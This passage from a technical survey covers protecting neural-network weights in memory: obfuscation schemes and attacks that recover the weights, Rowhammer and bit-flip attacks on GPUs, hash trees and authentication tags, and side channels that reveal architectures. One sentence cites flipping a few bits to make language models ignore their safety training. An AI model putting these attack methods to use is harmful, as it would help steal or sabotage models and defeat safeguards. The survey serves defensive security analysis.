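The test images fall into 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Changing about 2,000 of ResNet-101's roughly 44 million weights reduced its accuracy almost to that level. Only restoring the first layer delays the start of an inference, and this takes an estimated 1 to 4 microseconds.

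These figures apply to a thief who runs the stolen copy unchanged. More than 99.99% of the weights are still correct, and Cai and colleagues report no test of an attacker who retrains the network. The protection depends on hiding which weights changed. A shift of 0.1 helps hide them by keeping them within the normal range for their layer. The researchers also recalculated the gradients on the altered networks to see whether the same weights would rank highest. The weights with the 1,000 largest gradients in each layer included an average of 14% of the altered weights in ResNet-101 and 41% in VGG-16.

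The altered weights are much easier to find if the attacker has the public model the developer started from. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a large difference from the public value suggests that the weight was altered. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, used such differences to locate over 99% of the altered weights in a small language model. They also attacked NNSplitter, a 2023 scheme that similarly changes a small fraction of the weights. After retraining on at most 1% of the original amount of training data, their copies averaged 90.5% accuracy, compared with 91.1% when the weights had no protection. They did not test Cai's method, but it has the same weakness.

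### Shuffling and re-encoding the values

DNNCloak, which also hides a network's layer structure, shuffles the weights inside each small filter and encrypts only the record of their original order. For a 3-by-3 filter, that record takes up to 36 bits, and another 9 bits mark which weights the design has pruned. The chip therefore encrypts less than 6 bytes for every 72 bytes of weights.

Nine weights can be arranged in 362,880 ways, and a network has many thousands of filters. Che and Wang report that an attacker who retrained from the shuffled weights did no better than one facing full encryption. But shuffling leaves every value visible, along with anything that does not depend on the order, such as the sum of a filter's weights. An attacker with the public model could work on each filter separately, matching its nine values to nine nearly identical public values, and the retraining test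 does not cover this attack.

In simulations of four networks, DNNCloak spent 14% less time on memory accesses than an unprotected accelerator. It was faster because pruning had removed the smallest 40% of its weights, while the unprotected networks kept all of theirs. Without pruning, DNNCloak took 26% longer than the unprotected accelerator, and full encryption took 59% longer. Pruning would also have reduced the time full encryption took, so the fairer comparison is between the two figures without pruning.

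In *Cross-Layer Security Through Multi-Level Cell Memories* (2026), Tobar, Nassar and Henkel proposed a different way to disguise weights, by encoding them for external memory made of multi-level cells. Each cell stores several bits as one of several physical states. A cell with four states, for example, holds two bits. Circuits on the accelerator chip decode the weights. The method requires no changes to the network or its training, and the paper describes the effect on inference speed as negligible.

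How well such an encoding hides the weights depends on how much it varies. If each weight value always became the same pattern of states, the most common pattern would probably represent zero or a number near it, because most networks have many more small weights than large ones. An attacker could start with the most common patterns and work out others from there, much as a codebreaker uses letter frequencies. Changing the encoding unpredictably from one address to the next would prevent this, but would require something close to a keystream.

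### Why 2³⁸⁷⁵ orderings give little security

Several protections for language models on phones and PCs shuffle whole columns of weights. They divide the work between a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is secure but slow, and an ordinary GPU that the attacker can observe. The GPU multiplies by the shuffled weights, and the TEE corrects the order of the results. Shuffling suits this arrangement because, unlike AES encryption, it still lets the GPU calculate the right numbers.

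A layer with 512 output channels has 512 columns, which can be arranged in about 2³⁸⁷⁵ ways. A 128-bit key has only 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the shuffle might seem far stronger. But with a good cipher, a key that is almost right is no more use than one that is completely wrong. With a shuffle, an attacker may be able to place one column correctly without knowing anything about the others. The first column then needs at most 512 comparisons, the second at most 511, and so on:

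512 + 511 + … + 1 = 131,328

That is about 2¹⁷ comparisons, which a computer can make almost instantly.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Game of Arrows* that a public model makes such comparisons possible. Their attack, ArrowMatch, treats each column as an arrow. Fine-tuning hardly changes the arrow's direction, shuffling only changes the order of the columns, and scaling (multiplying a column by a secret number) only changes the arrow's length. In the example below, the private columns differ slightly from the public ones, and the protection has shuffled and scaled them. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between two columns, which is 1 when they point the same way.

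| Exposed column | Public column A (1, 2) | Public column B (3, 1) | Public column C (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5.8, 2.2) | 0.74 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| (−0.45, 1.05) | 0.65 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| (3.3, 5.7) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Each exposed column has one obvious match, and comparing the lengths of the two columns gives an estimate of the secret scale. Real columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, so chance matches are even less likely. ArrowMatch recovered the weights with over 98% accuracy. Its copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made without access to the weights, compared with 1.70 times for copies made from unprotected weights.

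Shuffling can also fail when no public model is available. If a device reshuffles the same weights with a new key, each column still contains the same numbers, so an attacker can match the two versions. This cancels much of the benefit of changing keys, though it doesn't reveal the original order.

### Masks that share a direction

The same researchers proposed a replacement called ArrowCloak in *Game of Arrows* (August 2025). Before shuffling, it adds a different multiple of one secret column to each column of weights, which changes their directions. They argued that breaking it would require solving a well-known hard problem in cryptography. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* broke it a year later. ArrowCloak is weak because every change lies along the same secret column, which leaves 767 of the 768 dimensions in the space unmasked.

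In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that many published schemes have related weaknesses. They described seven of these schemes as combinations of four operations: shuffling columns, scaling columns, changing a few weights, and adding a mask confined to a few directions. Xiong, Sun and colleagues had introduced such a mask in *LoRO* in 2025, after finding statistical weaknesses in earlier protections.

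Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, works even when a scheme uses all four operations together. The attacker needs to see the disguised weights under several different keys, identify the public model and obtain a small amount of training data from the protected model's answers. The attacker then compares the versions to find which parts belong to the changing masks. Designers introduced regular key changes to stop attackers from accumulating information, but each change gives the attacker another version to compare.

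The researchers tested five published schemes and the full combination on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The copies had an average accuracy of between 90.0% and 90.6%, compared with 91.1% for unprotected weights and 62.5% for an attacker who had only the public model and the training data. The researchers also proposed a stronger disguise that mixes columns and rows together. It reduced the average to 62.2%, but they did not test it against an attack adapted to the new defence.

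These schemes aren't necessarily fast either. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one block of a small language model took 923 milliseconds under ArrowCloak. Only 6 of those went to the GPU's calculations, and the rest went to preparing, moving and correcting data. The prototype ran Python code inside the TEE, so a better implementation would reduce this overhead. Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude in *SLIM*, a 2026 proposal for the same problem, that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow because they communicate frequently with the TEE, and that the efficient ones are insecure.

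### A fixed set of random masks

Some designs also hide the activations that pass from the TEE to the GPU. The TEE adds random noise to them, the GPU multiplies the noisy values by the weights, and the TEE subtracts the noise's effect from the result. If the noise is new each time, it hides the data as well as a keystream does. But computing the noise's effect takes a multiplication as large as the one the TEE offloaded to the GPU.

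Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured this delay on an Intel processor with a language model of 8 billion weights. With fresh noise, the first word of an answer took 187 seconds. A faster method generates a few noise vectors (lists of random numbers) and computes their effects in advance, then mixes them in new random proportions each time. With ten vectors, the wait fell to 3.6 seconds.

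The mixtures are less random than they look. Suppose there is only one noise vector, (1, 2, 2), and the TEE adds a random multiple of it to the data (4, 1, 0). A multiple of 3 gives (7, 7, 6), and a multiple of 10 gives (14, 21, 20). In both cases, twice the first number minus the second is 7, the same as for the original data, because any multiple of the noise vector cancels out of that combination. The real system has 14,336 numbers and ten noise vectors, which leaves 14,326 independent combinations that the noise doesn't affect.

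The attacker controls everything outside the TEE and can choose the values the GPU sends into it. After observing enough noise to identify these combinations, the attacker can see how the TEE rearranges its data, which reveals the secret order of the weights. Saini and colleagues simulated the protocol of TransLinkGuard, a 2024 shuffling scheme, with noise prepared in advance. Recovering one layer's secrets took about 6 minutes for the model with 8 billion weights and 101 minutes for one with 405 billion. At that rate, recovering the secrets of all 32 layers in the smaller model would take just over three hours.

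Unlike ArrowMatch, this attack does not need a public model or any retraining, and it recovers the exact weights. The copy scored 82.34% on a set of mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran 13 times as fast because it no longer needed the TEE. Reusing noise vectors is the same mistake as reusing a keystream. Adding more vectors only made the attack proportionally slower. Choosing a random subset of them each time required the attacker to collect more observations, but the attack still succeeded.

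### When spoiling the copy is enough

A protection can make a stolen model work badly without keeping its weights secret. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the disguised models averaged about 40% accuracy when run unmodified. An attacker would do better by ignoring the stolen weights and training the public model, yet the same weights produced copies with 90% accuracy after the attack. SEAL, by contrast, left half the weights readable, but its retrained copies were no better than copies made without the weights.

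Spoiling the copy may be enough to enforce a licence, because the protection only has to make copying more trouble than paying. A manufacturer might want to stop customers from moving a model to unlicensed hardware or using it after a subscription ends, and most customers won't retrain a network to avoid a modest fee. Spoiling the copy may also be enough to protect a small model that a competitor could build from public data for less than the cost of an attack.

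It does not adequately protect a medical model whose weights may retain traces of patients' records, because those traces can survive even when the weights no longer work well together. It is also a poor choice for a security camera, where an attacker may want to find images that fool the network. Cai and colleagues found that images designed using the altered ResNet-101 reduced the original's accuracy from 77% to 60%, while images designed using the true weights reduced it to 24%.

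Disguising the weights is also not enough for a model that must stay valuable for years. Someone who copied weights disguised by ArrowCloak in 2025 could have kept them until researchers published an attack in 2026, and changing the protection afterwards would not have secured that copy.

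## Detecting altered or replayed weights

Because counter mode combines data and keystream by XOR, an attacker who can't read the weights can still flip chosen bits of them. Here the attacker changes an 8-bit weight of 5:

| | Original | After the attacker flips one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext in DRAM | 01100011 | 11100011 |
| Keystream | 01100110 | 01100110 |
| Decrypted weight | 00000101 (5) | 10000101 (−123) |

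The first bit of a signed 8-bit number counts for −128, so the weight falls from 5 to −123.

Direct encryption gives the attacker less control than counter mode, but a flipped bit can do more harm. AES mixes all 16 bytes of a block together, so flipping one bit of ciphertext makes the whole block decrypt to random values. A block holds eight 16-bit floating-point weights, and trained weights are mostly well below 1 in size. A random 16-bit pattern has a one-in-four chance of being an invalid number or having a size of at least 512, so the chance that this happens to at least one of the eight weights is 90% (1 − 0.75⁸). In counter mode, a flip typically has an effect that large only if it hits one particular bit of a weight's 16.

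### Finding the most harmful bits

Random bit flips do little damage to a network with 8-bit weights, because no single flip can change a weight by more than half its range. But an attacker who has a copy of the weights can search for the most damaging flips. The search uses gradients to rank the bits by how much flipping each one would increase the network's error, flips the most harmful bit, and repeats on the altered network.

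Rakin, He and Fan introduced this method in 2019. On an 8-bit ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93 million bits of weights, 13 chosen flips cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. A hundred random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. Breaking other quantised classifiers typically takes 10 to 20 flips. Attackers can also use flips to change a model's behaviour without breaking it. *PrisonBreak* (2025) describes making language models ignore their safety training with at most 25 flips.

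Encryption makes it harder for an attacker to choose which bits to alter, because an attacker who can't read the weights can't rank their bits. It gives no protection if the attacker already has the weights, as with a public model, or if the weights are in a format where altering almost any of them is enough for the attack.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

DRAM stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. When a program opens the same row many times in quick succession, charge leaks from neighbouring rows, and some of their bits flip before the memory refreshes them. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. The number of accesses needed to flip a bit has fallen from about 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type common in phones.

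In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a plug-in GPU. They found eight bits they could flip in four banks (sections of a memory chip) of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. Assuming that an attacker and a victim take turns on the same GPU, they tried four of the flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips changed the highest exponent bit, which multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, and each reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier from 80% to below 0.1%. The other two changed less significant bits and had almost no effect.

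The researchers moved the victim's data by a random distance before each attempt, so that the flip hit a different weight, rather than searching for a vulnerable one. Eight attempts were enough to remove over 99% of the classifiers' accuracy on average.

Later attacks produced far more flips:

| Attack | Year | Flips per bank on an RTX A6000 | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2025 | 2 | Ruined image classifiers |
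| GDDRHammer | 2026 | 129 | Gave a program access to all GPU and host memory |
| GPUThor | 2026 | 14,311 | Gave a program control of the host despite error correction |

Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, tested 25 NVIDIA cards and found nearly all the RTX A6000s vulnerable to bit flips. They flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use, rather than in the weights. An ordinary program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory and the host's, so an attacker who can corrupt memory can also steal a model.

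NVIDIA's main advice at the time was to switch on the cards' error-correcting code (ECC), which is off by default. ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in those 16 bytes and detect two, but three can pass as valid data. ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in Lin and colleagues' 2025 tests.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that ECC is not enough. With ECC off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation card, including 387 cases of two flips in the same 16 bytes and two cases of three. With ECC on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour and also took control of the host. The host takeover required four days of testing on the card to prepare, and its final stage took under two minutes.

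NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares research computers, summarises NVIDIA's new advice as combining ECC with an IOMMU, a circuit that limits which host memory a GPU can reach, and watching for unusual numbers of memory errors. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the attack's route to the host. Lin and colleagues report that one version of their attack, using three bit flips that ECC missed, worked with the IOMMU enabled.

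The results so far apply mainly to one generation of cards with GDDR6 memory. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the newer workstation cards or on an A30, which uses HBM, and GPUHammer caused none on an A100, which also uses HBM. However, laboratory tests have flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 accesses, so HBM isn't inherently immune.

### Why a checksum is not enough

Like ECC, a checksum is a short number calculated from the data without a secret key. It adds little overhead and works fairly well against Rowhammer, because the attacker can flip only cells that happen to be weak. But an attacker with an interposer can rewrite both the data and the checksum.

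Encrypting the checksum in counter mode doesn't stop an attacker from changing weights undetected. Suppose two weights are 5 (0101) and 3 (0011), and their checksum is their XOR, 0110. Flipping the first bit of the 5 changes the correct checksum to 1110, so the attacker also flips the first bit of the stored checksum. The same two flips work on the ciphertext, even if the attacker doesn't know the weights or the checksum. Cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs), which are common in storage and networking, have the same weakness.

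Keeping the checksum on the chip is better, because the attacker then has to change the weights without changing their checksum. But flipping the same bit in both weights does this, since 1101 and 1011 also give 0110. A checksum protects reasonably well against accidental errors and attackers with little control over which bits flip, but anyone who can write freely to memory can get around it.

### Authentication codes and replay

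A MAC is a tag made with a secret key, and the chance of guessing an 8-byte one is one in 2⁶⁴, or about one in 18 billion billion. The tag should cover more than the data:

tag = MAC(*K*, ciphertext ∥ address ∥ version number)

Including the address stops an attacker from moving a valid block and its tag to another address. Including the version number lets the chip detect a replay, in which an attacker restores old data and its matching tag. For example, a manufacturer might send a door camera a new model because certain glasses fooled the old one. If the chip didn't check the version number, an attacker who had copied the old model's ciphertext and tags could restore them and bring back the weakness, without breaking the encryption or forging a tag.

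The version number prevents replay only if the chip checks the data against the current number. If the chip stores its version numbers in DRAM, the attacker can restore the old number along with the data and the tag, and all three will match.

### The hash tree

A hash tree solves this problem by keeping one small value on the chip that depends on everything in memory. The chip calculates an 8-byte tag for each 64-byte block of data. Eight tags fill another 64-byte line, which gets its own tag. This repeats until only one line remains, the root, which stays on the chip.

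An attacker who restores an old block must also restore its old tag. That changes the line containing the tag, so the line no longer matches its own tag one level up. The attacker would have to restore every line up to the root, but cannot access the root itself.

Sixteen gibibytes of memory contain 2²⁸ (about 268 million) blocks. An eight-way tree needs ten levels to cover them, since nine cover only 134 million. Checking one block can require fetching up to nine more lines from DRAM. An on-chip cache usually reduces that number, because the chip can stop at any line it has already checked. The top five levels take up only about 75 KB.

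Reading a large array from start to finish adds less memory traffic per block, because each line of tags covers eight consecutive blocks. The first level of the tree adds one-eighth to the traffic, the next adds one sixty-fourth, and the whole tree adds about 14%. Processors usually build the tree over the version numbers and keep a separate tag for each block of data, which adds another 12.5% (8 bytes for every 64). The total is about 27%, close to the 28% to 30% that *SeDA* reports from simulations of this arrangement.

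The tree suits large models poorly, as Intel's SGX shows. *Securator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) reports that the first version of SGX used a tree and could protect at most 256 MB. The later server version protects up to 512 GB, but Intel dropped the tree and, with it, its protection against replay. Battering RAM, a 2025 attack that uses an interposer, exploits the lack of replay protection.

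### Removing the tree

An accelerator that computes its own version numbers, as MGX does, can detect replayed data without an integrity tree, because an old copy of a block fails the tag check against the current version number.

TNPU, a 2022 design, keeps a table with one version number for each tile. According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, the table sits in a 128 KB region of the host's protected memory, and that region has its own integrity tree. The region is small enough that the tree needs only four levels. Reading the model requires checking a tag for each 64-byte block but no tree.

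Those tags still add 12.5% to the traffic, and caching them helps little. Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated TNPU on a small accelerator with an 8 KB tag cache. About 35% of lookups missed the cache, and the accelerator ran 27% slower than an unprotected one, compared with 45% slower under processor-style protection.

These figures come from a paper on a competing design. The same simulation gives GuardNN a slowdown of 64% in one part of the paper and 75% in another, relative to the unprotected accelerator. GuardNN's designers reported a slowdown of about 5%. Much of the gap probably comes from the size of the tagged blocks. The simulation gave GuardNN a tag for every 64 bytes and no tag cache, so every data access required a second access for the tag. GuardNN's designers recommend a tag for every 512 bytes.

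### Matching tags to tiles

One 8-byte tag per 512 bytes adds 1.6% to the traffic if the chip uses all the data it fetches. But the chip needs the whole block to check the tag, so for a 288-byte tile it has to fetch another 224 bytes that it may not need yet. The problem is worse for activations, because neighbouring tiles often overlap and the next layer may divide the same array differently.

SecureLoop, a 2023 design tool by Lee, Yan and colleagues, chooses the tiles and the tagged blocks together. It calculates how the blocks line up with each tile, then searches for a good combination across layers by simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. In modelled designs, the resulting schedules ran up to 33% faster than schedules chosen without regard to security. Both sets of schedules were for secure accelerators, and encryption and checking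 still add overhead with SecureLoop.

*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, the February 2026 follow-up to SeDA, replaces the search with a simple formula. For two tiles of lengths *a* and *b* that overlap by *c*, the block length is the greatest common divisor of the three separate parts:

block length = gcd(*a* − *c*, *b* − *c*, *c*)

If one tile is 12 columns wide, the other is 10 and they share 4, the unshared parts are 8 and 6 columns wide and the shared part is 4. The greatest common divisor of these widths is 2, so two-column blocks fit both tiles exactly and the chip never fetches columns it doesn't need. But a block can't be wider than the overlap, which is only two columns for the 3-by-3 filters used in many image classifiers. Weight tiles normally don't overlap, so a single tag can cover a whole tile.

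### One tag per layer

Securator calculates a 32-byte tag for each block as the block is written or read, and XORs the tag into a running total on the chip instead of storing it separately. One total covers everything a layer writes, and others cover what the chip later reads back.

The totals should match because the chip reads each version of each block back once. Suppose a layer computes two tiles, A and B, in two passes. The tags in this example are shortened to four bits:

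| | Tag of A | Tag of B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial sums from pass 1 | 0011 | 0101 | 0110 |
| Final values from pass 2 | 1001 | 1110 | 0111 |

The total for writes is 0110 ⊕ 0111, or 0001. The layer reads the partial sums back to begin pass 2, adding 0110 to the read total, and the next layer reads the final values, adding 0111, so the reads also give 0001. XOR gives the same result in any order, so the next layer can use any tiling. If an attacker replaces the final A with its partial sum, the chip calculates the tag with the pass 2 version number and gets an unrelated value, so the totals differ.

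SeDA describes a weakness in this method. XOR gives the same result in any order, so if each tag depends only on a block's contents, an attacker can swap two blocks without changing the total. Securator prevents this by including the layer, version number and block position in each tag.

A different weakness remains in the published rules for inputs and weights, which the chip may read several times. Two identical tags cancel under XOR, so Securator checks for a total of zero after an even number of reads and the block's own tag after an odd number. If the chip reads a block three times and a bit flips after the first read, the second and third reads return the same wrong data, their tags cancel, and the total is still correct. Adding the tags as ordinary numbers and comparing the sum with three times the first tag would catch the change.

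In simulation, Securator ran 20.56% faster than TNPU, which would make it about 12% slower than an unprotected accelerator. Shrivastava and Sarangi built an FPGA prototype to show that the circuits fit into an existing accelerator, but the prototype could not raise an alarm.

The method requires the chip to read all the weights in a layer. If a language model uses only a few groups of weights for each token, the chip would never complete the total for the whole layer. Such a model would need a separate tag for each group, which is still a small number of tags.

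### SeDA's layered checks

SeDA (2025) tags larger blocks, chosen to fit the tiles, and XORs their tags into one tag per layer. It can also combine all the weights into a single tag for the model. These tags are few enough to fit on the chip, so checking them causes no extra memory traffic. The follow-up adds an intermediate level with one tag per tile.

Both papers simulated the same 13 networks on two accelerators, one modelled on Google's first TPU, with 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and the other on a Samsung phone NPU, with 10 GB/s. Neither design exists as a chip. The last column comes from the follow-up paper.

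| Protection | Data per tag | Slowdown, server / edge | Extra memory energy, server / edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor-style, with tree | 64 bytes | 22.0% / 21.1% | 30.8% / 29.7% |
| Processor-style, with tree | 512 bytes | 8.5% / 5.8% | 21.9% / 22.9% |
| MGX-style, no tree | 64 bytes | 10.9% / 11.0% | 13.8% / 12.9% |
| MGX-style, no tree | 512 bytes | 4.3% / 2.9% | 8.9% / 9.9% |
| SeDA and follow-up | A layer | Under 1% | Under 1.6% |

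MGX with 512-byte blocks comes within 5% of full speed, so SeDA's further gain is small. The follow-up's 87% energy improvement appears to be the share of the energy overhead that it removes. Reducing that overhead from 12.9% to 1.6% cuts total memory energy by only about 10%.

### A flaw in SeDA's encryption engine

SeDA also tries to encrypt faster with a single AES engine. To avoid repeating the keystream within a block, it XORs the engine's shared 16-byte output *S* with a different round key *k*ᵢ for each piece of the block. AES derives these round keys from its main key, one for each round of scrambling. The XORs need only a few extra logic gates, so the area barely grows with memory speed.

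But *S* still cancels when an attacker XORs two pieces of the same block:

*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂ ⊕ *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂

If both pieces are all zeros, which is common in neural networks, the result is *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂. That value is the same in every block encrypted under the same main key, so it will stand out as a frequent result. An attacker who finds it can cancel the round keys and is left with the shared keystream that SeDA was meant to avoid. With AES-128, the attacker can also recover the main key, because neighbouring round keys are so closely related that their XOR is enough to work out both, and either one leads back to the main key.

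The follow-up XORs *S* with combinations of round keys and adds the argument that a random-looking value remains random-looking after an XOR with an unknown constant. This holds for each piece alone, but the attacker compares two pieces that share the same value. AES-128 allows only 1,024 combinations in this scheme, so the most frequent differences would still stand out.

SeDA's way of stretching AES output loses the security advantage of AES over a smaller cipher. Running AES separately for every 16 bytes would fix this, and is probably practical given how small GuardNN's engines are. SeDA's integrity checks do not depend on the shared engine, so a designer could combine them with ordinary counter mode.

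### How late can the check come?

A tag for each block lets the chip reject bad data before using it. With a tag for each layer, the chip detects bad data only after computing with it, and with SeDA's model tag, only at the end of the inference.

For weights and activations, that is usually soon enough if the chip withholds its output until the check passes. The altered values affect only arithmetic inside the chip, and any activations it writes to DRAM in the meantime are encrypted. Withholding the output also prevents attacks that work out the weights by comparing correct and faulty outputs. Timing and memory addresses can still leak information if they depend on the data.

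Checking the model tag before releasing each token adds little delay, even for a large language model. If the chip reads all the weights for each token, the tag is ready almost as soon as the token is. If the check fails, the chip must discard both the token and what it added to the key-value cache, because later tokens would otherwise be computed from corrupted values.

A late check is less suitable for a car's vision system, which may have no time to repeat a failed inference and needs a safe fallback. Coarse tags also make repairs slower, because a failed model tag means reloading the whole model, while a failed block tag identifies the 64 or 512 bytes to reload. A single accidental bit flip would force the same reload, so it makes sense to keep ECC for ordinary errors and use the tags to catch what ECC misses.

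The chip needs to check instructions, page tables and anything else that controls it before using them, because a later check may not stop an attack in time. In GPUThor, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after ECC finds an error it can't correct. On a host without an IOMMU, Lin and colleagues used a corrupted page table to take control of the machine in less than one millisecond.

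## Hiding what memory addresses and traffic reveal

Encryption hides the data in each memory transfer, and authentication codes detect changes to it. Someone watching the bus can still see each transfer's address and timing, and whether it is a read or a write. Most networks go through the same steps for every input, so this information can reveal the architecture. In some systems the addresses also depend on the data, which can expose weights or users' prompts.

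### Finding layers in encrypted traffic

Each layer reads back any activations that the previous one wrote to DRAM, so the first read of a recently written address marks the start of a new layer. An observer can tell weights from activations because the chip never writes weights during inference. In this simplified trace, each address holds one value:

| Addresses | Access | What an observer can infer |
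|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Read | Input to layer 1 |
| 901–920 | Read | Weights of layer 1 |
| 101–150 | Write | Output of layer 1 |
| 101–150 | Read | Layer 2 has begun |
| 921–960 | Read | Weights of layer 2 |

Counting addresses gives the size of each layer, and the sizes can reveal its shape. A convolutional layer slides small filters over a stack of square maps, with one map for each channel. Each output channel has its own filter, which covers all the input channels. Suppose an observer counts 200,704 activations read, 401,408 written and 73,728 weights, and the layer leaves the maps the same size. If the maps are *w* values wide, the filters are *f* wide, and the layer has *c* input and *d* output channels, then:

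*w*² × *c* = 200,704

*w*² × *d* = 401,408

*f*² × *c* × *d* = 73,728

The output is twice the size of the input, so *d* = 2*c*. Substituting this into the third equation gives *f* × *c* = 192. Among filters up to 11 wide, only six widths divide 192 exactly:

| Filter width | Input channels | Values per map | Map width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 1,045.3 | Impossible |
| 2 | 96 | 2,090.7 | Impossible |
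| 3 | 64 | 3,136 | 56 |
| 4 | 48 | 4,181.3 | Impossible |
| 6 | 32 | 6,272 | 79.2, so impossible |
| 8 | 24 | 8,362.7 | Impossible |

The layer almost certainly has 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 56-by-56 maps. A filter 12 wide would also fit the counts, but designers hardly ever use one that large. Many layers output smaller maps than they take in, which adds unknowns and often leaves an attacker with several possible sets of dimensions.

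### Recovering architectures from the bus

In 2018, Hua et al. showed that an attacker who can feed inputs to an accelerator and watch its encrypted off-chip traffic can infer a convolutional network's structure. Their method left 24 possible structures for AlexNet, an early image classifier. An attacker can train each candidate and keep the most accurate one. Bad candidates can be ruled out early in training. For SqueezeNet, another classifier, this took three passes through the training data, compared with about 70 for full training.

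In *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava repeated the attack on simulated traffic from four small networks and found between one and eight possible structures for each. In *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023), Weerasena and Mishra narrowed the choice further and fully recovered the structures of four well-known networks, including AlexNet. Their attack also uses how the accelerator reuses data among its arithmetic units, so the attacker needs to see traffic inside the accelerator as well as on the DRAM bus.

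The 2018 attack could also recover weights if the accelerator saved traffic by skipping zeros. Suppose an output is 3 − 2*x*, where *x* is an input the attacker controls, −2 is the secret weight and 3 is a secret constant called the bias. The network replaces negative results with zero, so the chip stops writing this output once *x* reaches 1.5. The attacker sees one write fewer and learns, without decrypting anything, that the weight is the bias divided by −1.5.

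Memory traffic is harder to interpret on GPUs because their software splits each layer into small programs called kernels, and caches serve some reads before they reach memory. A typical network runs between 65 and 1,500 kernels. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) attacked an ordinary NVIDIA GPU using only the addresses on its memory bus and events on its link to the host. The attack is named after the published version of the paper, *DeepSniffer* (2020).

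Identifying kernels by duration and traffic alone got about 30% of them wrong. For DeepSniffer, Hu and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from speech recognition that uses neighbouring words to work out an unclear one. Their model learned which layers tend to follow which. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) reports a layer error rate of 0.08 for DeepSniffer. This rate is the number of layers an attacker would have to add, remove or replace to correct the result, divided by the true number of layers.

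Knowing the architecture also helped Hu and colleagues fool the network. Their doctored images succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% without that knowledge. The attack requires physical access to only one device, and the results apply to every device running the same model.

### Counting the non-zero values

Accelerators for sparse networks, which contain many zeros, usually compress their data. The amount of traffic then depends on how many values are non-zero, so the equations above no longer hold. HuffDuff, a 2023 attack, uses the number of non-zero values as evidence instead.

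Shrivastava and Sarangi (2023), in *SparseLock*, explain the method. The attacker supplies images in which a single pixel is non-zero and moves that pixel from the edge towards the middle. A pixel in the middle affects as many outputs as the filter is wide. Near the edge it affects fewer, because part of the filter hangs over the side. For a one-dimensional image and a filter without zeros, the number of non-zero outputs is:

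| Filter width | Pixel at the edge | Second position | Third | Fourth | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Encrypting the weights makes no difference, because it doesn't change how many outputs are zero. HuffDuff mainly recovers filter sizes. When Shrivastava and Sarangi tried the method on a five-layer network, the effect was strongest in the first layer and weakened in later layers but did not disappear.

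*NeuroPlug* (2024), a later defence for NPUs, groups the information all these attacks use into four measures: the number of accesses, the distance between them, their timing and the volume of data. A defence that disguises only one of these may leave the attacker enough information in the other three.

### Weights from an enclave's memory accesses

Software can leak weights through its memory accesses too. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a small 11-input network running inside an SGX enclave. SGX encrypts the enclave's memory, but the operating system still controls when the program runs and can see which 4 KB pages it uses. The attacker needs administrator rights and knowledge of the network's architecture, but no physical access.

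The leak comes from activation functions, which a network applies to each neuron's sum. Many of them use the exponential function, and common implementations of that function run different code for small, medium and large numbers. An attacker who changes the network's input and sees different code run learns that the sum has just crossed a known threshold.

Suppose a neuron computes *w* × *x* + *b*, and the path changes at sums of 0.35 and 1.04. If those changes happen when *x* is 0.1 and 0.33, the weight is (1.04 − 0.35) ÷ (0.33 − 0.1), or 3. The bias *b* is then 0.05.

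Spielman and colleagues recovered every weight and bias in the first layer. About 20 runs per weight gave an average error below 1%, and 55 runs gave more than five correct decimal places. An earlier method that used only the network's outputs needed about 100 runs per parameter. Spielman and colleagues could recover parameters from deeper layers only partially and under specific conditions, so the attack is still far from able to copy a large model.

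They found similar code in many popular machine-learning libraries. An accelerator can avoid this leak by computing activation functions in a circuit that takes the same steps for every value. Software can also do this, as cryptographic libraries already do, but it usually runs somewhat slower as a result.

### Oblivious RAM

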